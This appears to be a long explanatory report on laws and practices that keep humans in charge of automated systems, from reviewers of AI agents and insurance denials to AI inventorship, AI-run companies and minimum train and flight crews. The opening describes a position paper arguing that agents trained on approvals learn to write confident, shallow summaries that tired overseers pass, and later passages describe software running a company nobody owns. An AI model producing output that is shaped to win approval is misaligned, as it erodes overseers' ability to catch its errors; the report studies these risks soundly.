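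The paper also describes how the agent could learn from bad oversight. If developers treat each approval as a sign of success and use it in training, a tired user who approves a confident but shallow summary teaches the agent to write more like it. These summaries are easier to approve, so the next user looks even less closely. The argument is plausible, but this is a position paper with no experiment. Its evidence comes from studies of other kinds of automation, reports by programmers and some early research on language models. It doesn't show how fast the decline happens or how many overseers it affects.

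Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that keeps changing. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough, because agents are improving so fast. Anthropic's figures partly support the objection, since users did change how they supervised agents, but we would need to know whether the change helped them catch errors.

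### When oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that a weak reviewer isn't necessarily better than none. He examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. An official who would hesitate to let a flawed algorithm decide about someone's benefits may accept it if a caseworker has the last word. If the caseworker then misses an error, the official and the company that built the system can blame the caseworker.

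Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for a decision before using one, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could examine both claims before the agency went ahead.

The claim that weak oversight legitimises bad systems is hard to test, because we don't know what governments or companies would have done without the rules. Some might have kept the decision with people, as Green hopes, but others might have automated it completely. The Cigna case seems to support him, since a doctor's signature made the refusals look like medical decisions. SCHUFA is evidence against the claim, because the rule against fully automated decisions gave OQ a legal argument based on how little influence the human in the process had.

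The anthropologist Madeleine Elish studied who takes the blame when such arrangements fail. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public discussion focused on the pilots' errors, although they had to take over suddenly and the automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude.

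Another example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's idea allows that the human may also be at fault, and investigators found that Vasquez had been watching her phone. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and people are bad at staying alert for hours when nothing happens.

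Sometimes the organisation is blamed for a bad decision rather than the person who reviewed it. Cigna's patients sued the company, not the doctors who had signed the denials. Liability rules can therefore help protect reviewers by making the organisation pay when it gives them an impossible task.

### Review that works

None of this evidence shows that human review has to fail. In MASAI, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while pairs of radiologists working without it found 5.0. The AI scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest scores, which reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. Results published in 2026 showed that cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI group, so having only one radiologist read low-risk scans doesn't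 seem to have let more cancers through.

The MASAI trial shows that reviewers' time can be protected without requiring the same number of minutes for every case. At least one radiologist read every scan, and two read the hard ones. A law that required five minutes for each insurance denial would prevent what happened at Cigna but waste doctors' time on obvious duplicate claims. Legislators could instead limit how many cases a reviewer may handle in a day and let the reviewer decide how to divide the time.

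Reviewers can also decide before they see the machine's answer, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two similar ones, in which people had to wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it, on 199 volunteers choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Together, the three designs reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they didn't eliminate the problem. People also tended to dislike the designs that helped most. Deciding first takes time too, because the reviewer has to do much of the work that the software was supposed to save.

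An organisation can keep reviewers looking for mistakes by hiding known ones, called seeded errors, among the real cases. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7 percent of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Errors are also rare for people who review a good AI system. Wolfe and other colleagues later found that people detected more of the rare objects when they had short bursts of practice with frequent objects and immediate feedback. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

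Seeded errors also make it possible to estimate how many real errors get through:

real errors ≈ real errors caught ÷ share of seeded errors caught

Suppose an insurer plants 100 wrong denials among a reviewer's cases, and she catches 60. If she also catches 30 wrong denials that the insurer didn't plant, there were probably about 50 of those, and about 20 reached patients. This estimate is only good if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The insurer must also remove any planted denials she misses before they reach a patient.

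An override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer rejects the software's recommendation, is harder to interpret alone. If it drops from 8 percent to 2 percent, the software may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped reading. Seeded errors can distinguish these explanations, because a reviewer who still catches them is still reading. Review times also help, and a time as short as 1.2 seconds a claim is clear evidence that the reviewer isn't reading. For less obvious cases, Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the cases become more complex.

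The paper warns that such records are also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use them to judge performance. A reviewer who knew that her override rate counted might reject a few good recommendations to look attentive. The paper therefore recommends combining monitoring with changes to the job, such as breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. It also says that reviewers should not benefit from approving the output, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

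Most of these measures cost money, so an organisation that uses software to save on staff has little reason to adopt them voluntarily. From December 2027, the AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs from their high-risk systems for at least six months. If the logs include the reviewer's response, European regulators could calculate how long each review took and how often reviewers overruled the software. They could then ask for a seeded test wherever the reviews looked too fast.

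## Inventors and company directors who must be human

A human who reviews dismissals or insurance claims at least has a case to look at. Patent inventors and company directors must also be human, but the offices that record their names rarely ask what they did.

### Stephen Thaler's machines

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, has spent years seeking legal protection for things he says his AI systems made by themselves. Starting in 2018, he filed patent applications in Britain, the United States and elsewhere for a flashing emergency lamp and a food container with a fractal surface. He named his AI system DABUS as the inventor and said he had not helped conceive either invention.

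The US Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, decided that the word means a human being, partly because the Act also uses "himself or herself" to refer to the inventor. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in 2023.

Britain's Patents Act 1977 requires applicants to name the inventor and, if that is someone else, to explain how they acquired the right to a patent. Thaler claimed the right because he owned DABUS. The Court of Appeal ruled against him by two to one in 2021. Birss, who later wrote the leading judgment in *Mazur*, dissented because he thought Thaler had complied by honestly stating who he believed the inventor was. In December 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected Thaler's appeal. It held that an inventor must be a natural person, meaning a human and not a company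 or machine, and that owning a machine does not give anyone the right to patent what it produces.

Thaler's copyright case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, concerned a picture by another of his systems, the Creativity Machine. According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, his 2019 application described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine" and listed the machine as its only author. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and a federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 2025 that the author must be human. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court refused without comment to hear the case.

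The Supreme Court's refusal to hear Thaler's case ended it but did not settle the law for good. The Court does not endorse a ruling by declining to review it, and Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) points out that the justices could still take up the question later. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* therefore goes too far in arguing that the refusal in effect applies the principle nationwide. In practice the difference is small, since the Copyright Office applies the same rule to applicants from every state.

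Thaler lost because he insisted on crediting the machine. In the copyright case, he gave up the argument that he was the author. The UK Supreme Court said his patent case might well have ended differently if he had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool. So although the rulings prevent people from naming a machine as the inventor or author, they do much less to prevent people from naming themselves.

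The rules also don't stop machines from inventing. A company can make and sell a lamp that an AI system designed, but without a human inventor it can't get a patent to stop competitors from copying the lamp.

### Conception

US patent law treats whoever conceived an invention as its inventor. Conceiving an invention means forming in one's mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The inventor must have a particular solution, not just a goal or a research plan, and it must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could build it without extensive research.

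The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies this test to AI. It compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. Under the guidance, AI systems may "generate ideas" but remain tools of the person who conceived the invention.

The previous guidance, from February 2024, borrowed a test that courts use to decide who counts as a joint inventor. It asked whether the human had made a significant contribution, and warned that merely recognising an AI system's output as an invention might not qualify. The office has withdrawn that approach, reasoning that an AI system isn't a person and so can't be a joint inventor. Examiners therefore no longer weigh a lone inventor's contribution against the machine's. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, compare the change to telling referees to focus on different things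 under the same rules, and expect examiners to be more willing to grant patents.

### One molecule out of a thousand

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 molecules that might treat a disease, and a chemist picks one. US courts have required the inventor of a chemical compound to know its structure and a workable way to make it. The chemist doesn't need to know that the drug will work. In a 1994 case about the AIDS drug AZT, the Federal Circuit decided that a company's scientists had conceived the drug's use against HIV before government researchers confirmed that it worked.

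The idea for an invention has to originate with the inventor. On a literal reading, the chemist might pass the test by studying the molecule until she understood it and knew how to make it, but anyone could do that with a molecule in a published patent without becoming its inventor. If a colleague had given her the structure, the colleague would be the inventor, but when an AI system gives it to her, no one else qualifies as the inventor under the law. The guidance doesn't address whether choosing the molecule is enough to make her the inventor.

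What she contributed probably matters as follows, though this is an inference from the general test:

| What the chemist did | Her claim to be the inventor |
|---|---|
| Took the molecule that the AI ranked first | Weak, because the AI supplied both the structure and the reason to choose it |
| Rejected the AI's ranking and chose another molecule for reasons of her own | Better, but she still didn't devise the structure |
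| Changed the molecule to make it less toxic | Strong for the changed molecule |
| Discovered that the molecule treats a different disease | Strong for the new use, but not for the molecule |

The patent office is unlikely to find out which of these happened. Under its guidance, it presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, and it doesn't ask applicants to disclose their use of AI. The chemist must sign a declaration that she believes she is an original inventor, and she could go to prison for a deliberate lie. But if she has read a guidance document that calls AI a tool, she could sincerely believe she is an inventor.

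A competitor has more reason to check, because a patent that names the wrong inventor may be invalid. In a lawsuit, the competitor could demand the chemist's notebooks and her exchanges with the AI system. But Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, estimated in 2001 that at most about 2 percent of patents are ever litigated. The share is higher for successful drugs, since makers of generic versions profit from defeating the patents. The chemist's role may therefore be seriously examined only if the molecule turns out to be very lucrative, perhaps ten years after she chose it.

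Copyright officials ask about AI but rely on what applicants tell them. In 2022 the Copyright Office registered Kristina Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. It then learned from social media posts that she had made the pictures with Midjourney, an image generator, and limited the registration to her text and arrangement of the material. An author who had not disclosed using AI might have kept the full registration.

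The inventor's role is also unlikely to pay much by itself. Researchers' contracts usually transfer patent rights to the employer, and the law doesn't require an inventor to hold a licence. If a company needs only someone who can honestly say she chose the molecule, it can use any competent chemist on its staff.

### The rules for directors

Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires a corporation's board to have one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". More than two-thirds of the largest US companies are incorporated in Delaware. The board must manage the business or direct its management, so it can leave daily decisions to others.

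In Britain, section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have at least one director who is a natural person, but the other directors may be companies. In 2015 Parliament passed a section that would require every director to be human, with exceptions, but ministers had not brought it into force by 2025.

British law also requires directors, once in office, to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence (Companies Act 2006, sections 173 and 174). A director who approved whatever an AI system proposed would probably breach both duties. But a company registers its directors' names before they have made any decisions, and usually nobody examines how they work unless the company fails or someone sues.

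Delaware's rule that a corporation's directors must be human doesn't apply to its limited liability companies (LLCs). An LLC protects its owners, called members, from its debts, and they can choose almost any form of management in a contract called the operating agreement. The manager can be another company, so the statute doesn't require a human manager.

### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that existing LLC laws would let software run a company that nobody owns. His method has four steps:

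1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to act as a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person transfers the software, and whatever else it needs, to the company.
4. The person leaves, so the company has no members.

The company would still be a legal person that could own property and sign contracts. The software wouldn't need any legal rights, because the operating agreement would make its outputs the company's decisions.

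The last step is the most doubtful because, under a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replies that members can override this rule in the operating agreement. If that fails, he suggests that two LLCs could own each other, so that each has a member but no human owns either. Under Delaware's statute, an LLC with no members dissolves unless someone joins within 90 days or another period that the agreement sets.

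Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on AI liability, objects that courts would not read these statutes so literally. Legislators wrote them for businesses that people own, and a judge could conclude that a company without people defeats their purpose. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thinks such companies are legally possible and fears that criminals would use them. He doubts that states would ban them, because states compete for registration fees.

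Even if a court accepted the scheme, the company would still need people. It would need a lawyer to represent it in federal court. It might also find a bank harder to persuade than a registrar, because US banks generally have to identify a human who controls a company before they open an account for it.

### Delaware's proposed AI company

A draft bill, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) explains that an AIC would need no directors, executives or employees. The state would first test AICs for 30 months in companies that a committee had approved. Legislators could take up the bill in January 2027.

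Unlike Bayern's company, an AIC would have an owner, called its member. During the trial, the member must be a company or another organisation. It must swear that it can shut down the agent, and must name a human point of contact. The parts of the draft that govern applications do not require this contact to supervise the agent, so the contact would have even less to do than a director.

The owner would be liable for the AIC's debts only if it had given the company too little capital or had used it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. James Comer, who chairs the US House oversight committee, wrote to the governor in October that the plan could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). Delaware's Secretary of State,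 Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has denied that the aim is to shield anyone. WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* quotes her describing the plan as an attempt to define "where exactly liability lands".

A capital requirement protects victims only if the owner can't avoid it by dividing the business. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes this point in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Suppose an AI-run company holds $1 million and causes $1 million of damage. It can pay in full. If the owner split the business into ten companies with $100,000 each, and one of them caused the same damage, the victims would get a tenth of their loss. People can split ordinary companies too, but each new AI-run company costs almost nothing to create or staff. Zucca adds that many of these companies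 may run on the same AI model, so one defect could cause them all to do harm at once.

Delaware's committee could refuse applicants who tried this. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it did, because the draft requires committee members to keep the records confidential. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that many of the records would also be exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

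AI agents can already manage a business without a new kind of company. Quinn describes a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna handles stock and prices and hires staff. The AIC would mainly change who is accountable for the agent's decisions.

### Laws against AI personhood

Four US states have banned legal personhood for AI, meaning the capacity to hold rights and duties of its own, according to Alexander and Caviola's *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota and Utah did so between 2022 and 2024, and Tennessee followed in April 2026. Tennessee House Republicans cite the appointment of robots as chief executives as one reason for the Tennessee bill in *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

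The four laws change little for now, since no US state recognises AI systems as persons. They mainly stop judges from doing so later. Alexander and Caviola also note that these laws leave open whether something that isn't a person may run a corporation.

A newer bill in the Ohio General Assembly would close that gap by forbidding AI systems to serve as an officer, director or manager of a company, and the Missouri House of Representatives has considered a similar ban. Neither state was among the four with a law in force when Alexander and Caviola wrote in September 2026. Even if both bills passed, they might not affect an AIC formed in Delaware that did business in Ohio or Missouri, because US courts usually judge a company's internal management under the law of the state where it was formed.

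Alexander and Caviola think such bans are premature. They argue that an AI agent with its own money could pay for the harm it caused, and that the threat of losing that money might give it a reason to obey the law. They concede that legal rights could also help a dangerous system accumulate wealth and power. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, consider AI personhood "unjustified and disastrous" and want natural persons to stay in control.

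A ban on AI directors would not by itself keep people in control, because a company could appoint a human who did whatever the software recommended.

### What a human name costs

Some people are already paid to serve as nominee directors, lending their names to companies while someone else makes the decisions, often to hide that person's identity. (Investors also use the term for directors they appoint to represent them, who may be very active.) In 2012 the Guardian and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists identified 28 nominees who between them were directors of more than 21,500 companies.

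That is an average of about 768 companies each. A nominee who spent 1,800 hours a year solely on this work could give each company about two hours and twenty minutes. Agents in Britain have typically advertised nominee directors for a few hundred pounds a year. At an assumed £300 per company, a nominee's companies would bring in about £230,000 a year, although the agent would keep some of it. Each company pays little for the nominee's name because almost any adult can be a director and the nominee spends so little time on the job.

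Nominee directors will lend their names for £300 partly because they rarely have to pay for what goes wrong. After the Weavering hedge fund in the Cayman Islands collapsed, a court found that its two directors, the founder's brother and stepfather, had signed documents without properly examining them. In 2011 it ordered each to pay $111 million. An appeals court overturned the order in 2015 because the fund had agreed to excuse its directors for anything short of wilful neglect or default.

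Since November 2025, new directors of British companies have had to verify their identity. This makes it harder to register a fictitious director, but a nominee who passes the check can still sign documents without reading them.

### A director's power to refuse

Directors can legally vote against a proposal, refuse to sign a document or resign, but the owners can usually replace them. In Britain, shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority vote, and Delaware gives most majority shareholders a similar power. Nominees may have even less protection. Some sign an undated resignation letter when they are appointed, and give the real owner a power of attorney to act for the company. If they refuse an instruction, the owner only has to date the letter and find another nominee.

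Directors who are not nominees can also have less power in practice than the law gives them. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. No shareholder could overrule the board, because a non-profit controlled the company. But nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

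A director's refusal has more force when she is hard to replace and has information that doesn't come from the people who want her approval. A director who would be personally liable also has a stronger reason to refuse. An AI-run company with one owner and one hired director might meet none of these conditions. The owner could replace the director at once, and the software would probably write the reports she relied on. If the software made thousands of contracts a day, she couldn't read them all, so her only effective way to refuse might be to shut down the whole business.

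## Required crews on trains, aircraft and docks

A company can replace a director who refuses an instruction and keep operating the same day, but replacing the people who run trains or unload ships takes much longer. The rules that require these workers also require someone to work during every hour of operation, not just to be listed on a register. Some of these rules are old enough to show what happens after technology removes the original reason for a job.

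### Firemen on diesel locomotives

On a steam locomotive, the engineer drove while the fireman fed the fire and kept up the boiler pressure. Diesel engines don't need anyone to do this. But in 1937, when diesels were still rare, US railroads agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on all but the smallest of them. The union later argued that firemen were needed to watch the track from the left side of the cab. The railroads replied that other crew members could do that on freight trains.

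In the summer of 1960, both sides agreed to let a presidential commission study the question. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963), the commission concluded after thirteen months that only passenger trains needed firemen. It recommended removing most of the other firemen's jobs by attrition, or not replacing people who retire or leave. Some junior men would lose their jobs sooner and receive benefits.

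The unions opposed the plan, and by the summer of 1963 a national rail strike was close. On 28 August Congress ordered the two sides into arbitration. Time reported that it had never done this before in peacetime. In November the arbitrators ruled that almost all the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains were "not necessary" and that the railroads should phase them out.

That figure is the number of firemen whose jobs the ruling covered, and the railroads did not dismiss them all at once. Both sides had accepted that men with long careers deserved some security. But attrition is slow. If 5 percent of 33,000 firemen left each year, nearly 20,000 would still be at work after ten years. The railroads would keep paying for work they didn't need, and young people who might have become firemen would have to find other jobs.

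The award lasted only two years, as Judge Leventhal recounted in a later appeal, but the dispute continued. The *PEB 177 Report*, by a later Presidential Emergency Board, describes "recurrent national crises" over actual and threatened strikes during the dispute. A national agreement in 1972 let the railroads phase out firemen on freight trains, 35 years after the railroads had agreed to put firemen on diesels.

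### Lift operators

Lift operators kept their jobs even longer after a machine could replace them. The automatic lift dates from 1900, but Americans took about five more decades to become comfortable with it, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*. If that is right, passengers' preferences did more than any law to keep operators in work. A strike by New York's lift operators and other building staff in 1945 kept many office workers from their desks and probably gave building owners another reason to install automatic lifts.

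The economist James Bessen looked at what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. Time's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away* reports that he attributed only the disappearance of lift operators largely to automation. Other occupations vanished for different reasons. For example, Quartz's *Over the last 60 years, automation has totally eliminated just one* reports that boarding-house keepers lost their customers and telegraph operators' technology became obsolete.

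Bessen's finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because he would count an occupation as surviving even if it lost nine-tenths of its jobs. The machines of that period also usually took over only some of a worker's tasks, so his finding may be a poor guide to AI systems that can do nearly all of them.

### Two people on a freight train

US train crews kept shrinking after the firemen left, from around five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. Today an engineer usually drives, while a conductor is in charge of the train and deals with dispatchers and breakdowns. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) set no minimum until 2024, when it required a crew of two unless one person would be at least as safe. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026).

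The rule has more exceptions than Rinehart's summary suggests. Small and regional railroads can keep one-person operations that they had run for two years. They can also start new ones by notifying the FRA, as long as the trains don't carry hazardous materials. The largest railroads need the FRA's approval and must submit a detailed risk assessment to get it.

Regulators were led to consider crew size by an accident at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013, when a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude, however, that crew size had contributed. In a later oil-train fire in North Dakota, crew members helped limit the damage, and the FRA argued that one person could not have done as much.

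In 2019 the FRA dropped an earlier proposal for a two-person rule because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. By 2024 it had no decisive new data on crew size, but it pointed to longer trains, some nearly three miles long, and to a rise of more than 40 percent in the rate of human-error accidents between 2013 and 2022. It also listed eight safety tasks that a conductor performs and automatic train control does not. A former engineer testified that his conductor had saved a small child on the track by running onto the nose of the locomotive to wave a warning after the horn and bell had failed.

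Judge Branch objected in dissent that the FRA had not named a single accident caused by having one crew member instead of two. The majority answered that major accidents are rare and that the agency did not have to wait for enough of them to prove its case. The statistics support the majority. Suppose one-person crews have a catastrophic accident once in 5 million trips, and two-person crews once in 10 million. A railroad that ran a million one-person trips a year would still have a 37 percent chance of going five years without a catastrophe, compared with 61 percent if it used two-person crews. National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person crews have been operating safely, but their record may be too short to show much.

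The FRA put the rule's cost at only $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for paperwork to keep or request exceptions. It left out the wages railroads could save by removing conductors, which could be far larger. If the rule kept 10,000 conductors whom railroads would otherwise cut, at $100,000 a year each, it would cost $1 billion a year. At $13 million per life saved, close to the value the US Department of Transportation uses, the conductors would have to prevent about 77 deaths a year to justify that cost by lives saved alone. They also prevent injuries and damage, and get broken-down trains moving, so the real threshold would be lower.

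The majority considered it speculative that the rule would stop railroads from using smaller crews, since they could apply for approval. But the rule will protect few conductors' jobs if the FRA grants approval readily, and if the FRA rarely grants it, railroads will lose savings that the agency's cost estimate leaves out.

The Trump administration defended this Biden-era rule in court, and BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, congratulated it on winning. The rail industry asked the full court in September to rehear the case (Curley 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*).

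Europe's one-person freight crews show that the practice is feasible, but European freight trains are usually much shorter than American ones. Even an excellent safety record in Europe would not prove that one person could safely handle a three-mile American train.

### Two pilots in an airliner

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied two ways of reducing airline crews. It examined whether extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, could be at least as safe as current practice. It also made a preliminary study of single-pilot operations, in which there might be only one pilot for the whole flight.

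*Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, June 2025) found that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with today's cockpits (quoted in AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). EASA's conditions for reconsidering include systems that monitor the pilot's health, manage workload and take over in an emergency (AVweb, *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*). The agency said single-pilot flights were "not foreseeable in the next decade" (AFM, *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*).

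The study found that nobody could yet show that smaller crews wouldn't cause more crashes, though it did not find that they would. EASA puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove a pilot. The FRA reversed its position on train crews largely by shifting this burden. In 2019 it declined to require a second crew member without evidence that one-person crews were less safe. In 2024 it required large railroads to have evidence that one-person crews were as safe before removing the second person.

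A second pilot protects passengers if the first becomes ill or makes a mistake. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could not get back in to stop him, which suggests that a pilot sleeping elsewhere on the plane protects passengers less than one in the next seat.

On long flights, airlines carry at least one extra pilot so that the others can rest, and the first of EASA's two options could make that pilot unnecessary. If a pilot costs $300 an hour, removing one from a ten-hour flight with 300 passengers would save a modest $10 a passenger, but that adds up to a lot of money across an airline's flights. Pilots' unions welcomed EASA's decision because they were concerned about both safety and jobs, and the safety evidence that persuades the agency also protects pilots'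 jobs.

### The dockworkers' contract

The dockworkers' union ILA (International Longshoremen's Association) and the employers' group USMX have a contract that limits automation at US East and Gulf Coast ports from 2024 to 2030. The text published by USMX forbids fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships.

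Workers may sit in an office to control the cranes that stack containers in the yard, but the contract requires at least one operator for each new crane when the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. One worker can operate several of these cranes at once, according to the Journal of Commerce (2024). If a yard had twelve new cranes and one person could safely run three, the contract would require twelve operators instead of four. At $63 an hour, the top basic wage by the end of the contract, the eight extra operators would cost $504 an hour.

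An employer who wants new technology other than the banned machines must first negotiate staffing with the local union, and an arbitrator decides if they can't agree. So the union can delay such technology, but only the banned machines are ruled out entirely.

The bans don't depend on any finding about safety. Remote control might be safer for crane operators, since it takes them off the dock. The ILA insists on keeping "a human being" in control and claims that no machine can beat skilled workers' productivity. If that is true, employers would have less reason to automate, though a slower machine could still save them money on wages. Employers also want automation to stack containers more densely, because the US has built hardly any new container terminals since 2009.

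The contract also pays dockworkers directly for work they have lost. Containers eliminated much of the labour of loading loose cargo, and since 1960 shipping companies have paid royalties on containers that union members did not pack or unpack. There are now three royalties of $1 a ton, two that supplement wages and one that pays for health care, as well as a newer royalty. A container ship with 50,000 tons of such cargo would bring in $150,000 from the first three. On the West Coast, another union accepted more machinery in 1960 in return for a fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed minimum earnings. S&P Global reports that the union's members have since struggled to offset past concessions on automated terminals.

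### Checkouts and driverless vehicles

Rhode Island's rule on staffed checkouts may help customers who dislike self-checkouts, and it keeps some cashiers in work, but it doesn't prevent disasters. A store with six self-checkouts would have to staff two ordinary checkouts, which would cost $40 an hour if each cashier earns $20. But the store could also comply by removing self-checkouts, so cashiers might gain fewer hours than two staffed checkouts would provide.

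Proposals for driverless vehicles often call for one person per vehicle. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills to require a trained human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed both. In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in driverless cars.

Requiring a human operator aboard self-driving trucks would cancel most of the savings from automation, because the operator would have to stay for the whole journey. If the usual limits on drivers' hours applied, the truck would also have to stop when the operator needed to rest. The safety benefit is doubtful too. A train conductor has separate work that nobody else on board is doing, but the truck's operator would have little to do except watch, which the safety driver in Uber's fatal test crash was also supposed to do.

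### Preventing disasters or sharing the gains

People defend these extra jobs by arguing that a second person prevents rare disasters, or that the job gives workers a share of what automation saves. Unions often use both arguments at once, which makes it hard to tell what would change their minds. Asking about two hypothetical offers can help. Someone who cares only about safety should accept a machine that does the second person's safety tasks better, and someone who cares only about income should accept full pay for the second person to stay at home.

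Disasters are too rare to provide enough evidence for the first defence on their own, so near misses are more useful. Regulators could record how often a second pilot or conductor catches an error, and test one-person and two-person crews on the same emergencies in simulators. In 2016, US accident investigators recommended that the FRA's accident reports record how many people were in the controlling cab. Railroads that win approval for one-person crews must now report safety data every year. They will probably apply first for their easiest routes, so a fair comparison would need two-person trains on similar routes with similar cargo.

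The second defence depends on who receives the money. If a rule costs employers $100 million a year, we would need to know how much reaches workers who would otherwise earn less, which workers those are, and how much results in higher prices or lost trade. Dockworkers' high pay may include a scarcity rent, since not everyone who wants such a job can get one, and shoppers who pay more for imported goods may be poorer than the dockworkers.

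If the aim is to share the savings, paying people directly is usually cheaper than making them do unnecessary work. Employers could install the better crane and give the operator part of what it saves, which is how the container royalties work. But the recipients may have no way to defend these payments later. Retired crane operators, unlike those still working at the port, can't strike if the employer stops paying.

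### Why a strike is stronger than a refused signature

The rules differ in who can remove them:

| Requirement | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Two people on US freight trains | The FRA, by a new rule or by approving exceptions; Congress; a court |
| Two pilots in European airliners | The European Commission, usually on EASA's advice |
| Operators and automation limits on East and Gulf Coast docks | The union and the employers together |
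| Staffed checkouts in Rhode Island | The state legislature |

Only the dockworkers vote on the requirement to employ them, and they got that vote because they could stop the ports. In October 2024, 45,000 of them struck for three days. Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025) reports that they suspended the strike after winning a 62 percent raise over six years, which would lift top hourly pay from $39 to $63. The raise depended on reaching an agreement about automation by 15 January. The union's president, Harold Daggett, said in *Securing the 61.5% Raise* (2024) that taking the raise immediately would have weakened the union's position on the rest of the contract. The two sides settled a week before the deadline, and nearly 99 percent of the members who voted approved the deal.

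The pressure that someone can exert by refusing to work depends roughly on

cost of each day's delay × days until a replacement starts

If a delay costs a company $100 a day, a doctor who refuses to approve a renewal costs it $100 when another doctor approves it the next day. If a port strike costs businesses $100 million a day and replacing the workers would take a month, the strikers can threaten losses of $3 billion.

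One crane operator who refused to work alone would be almost as easy to replace as the doctor. What makes the difference is that the operators refuse together, so there are few trained people left to take their places. Doctors or company directors could in principle do the same, but they work for many different organisations, and the refusal of any one of them rarely holds up the others. (Soldiers can refuse together too, but the law usually treats that as mutiny.)

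A small group can have this power if everyone else's work depends on it. In the 1960s, the firemen's union represented about 27,800 of the 670,000 employees of the largest railroads, or 4 percent, according to the Presidential Emergency Board's *PEB 164 Report*. Yet the dispute over their jobs brought the country close to a national rail strike.

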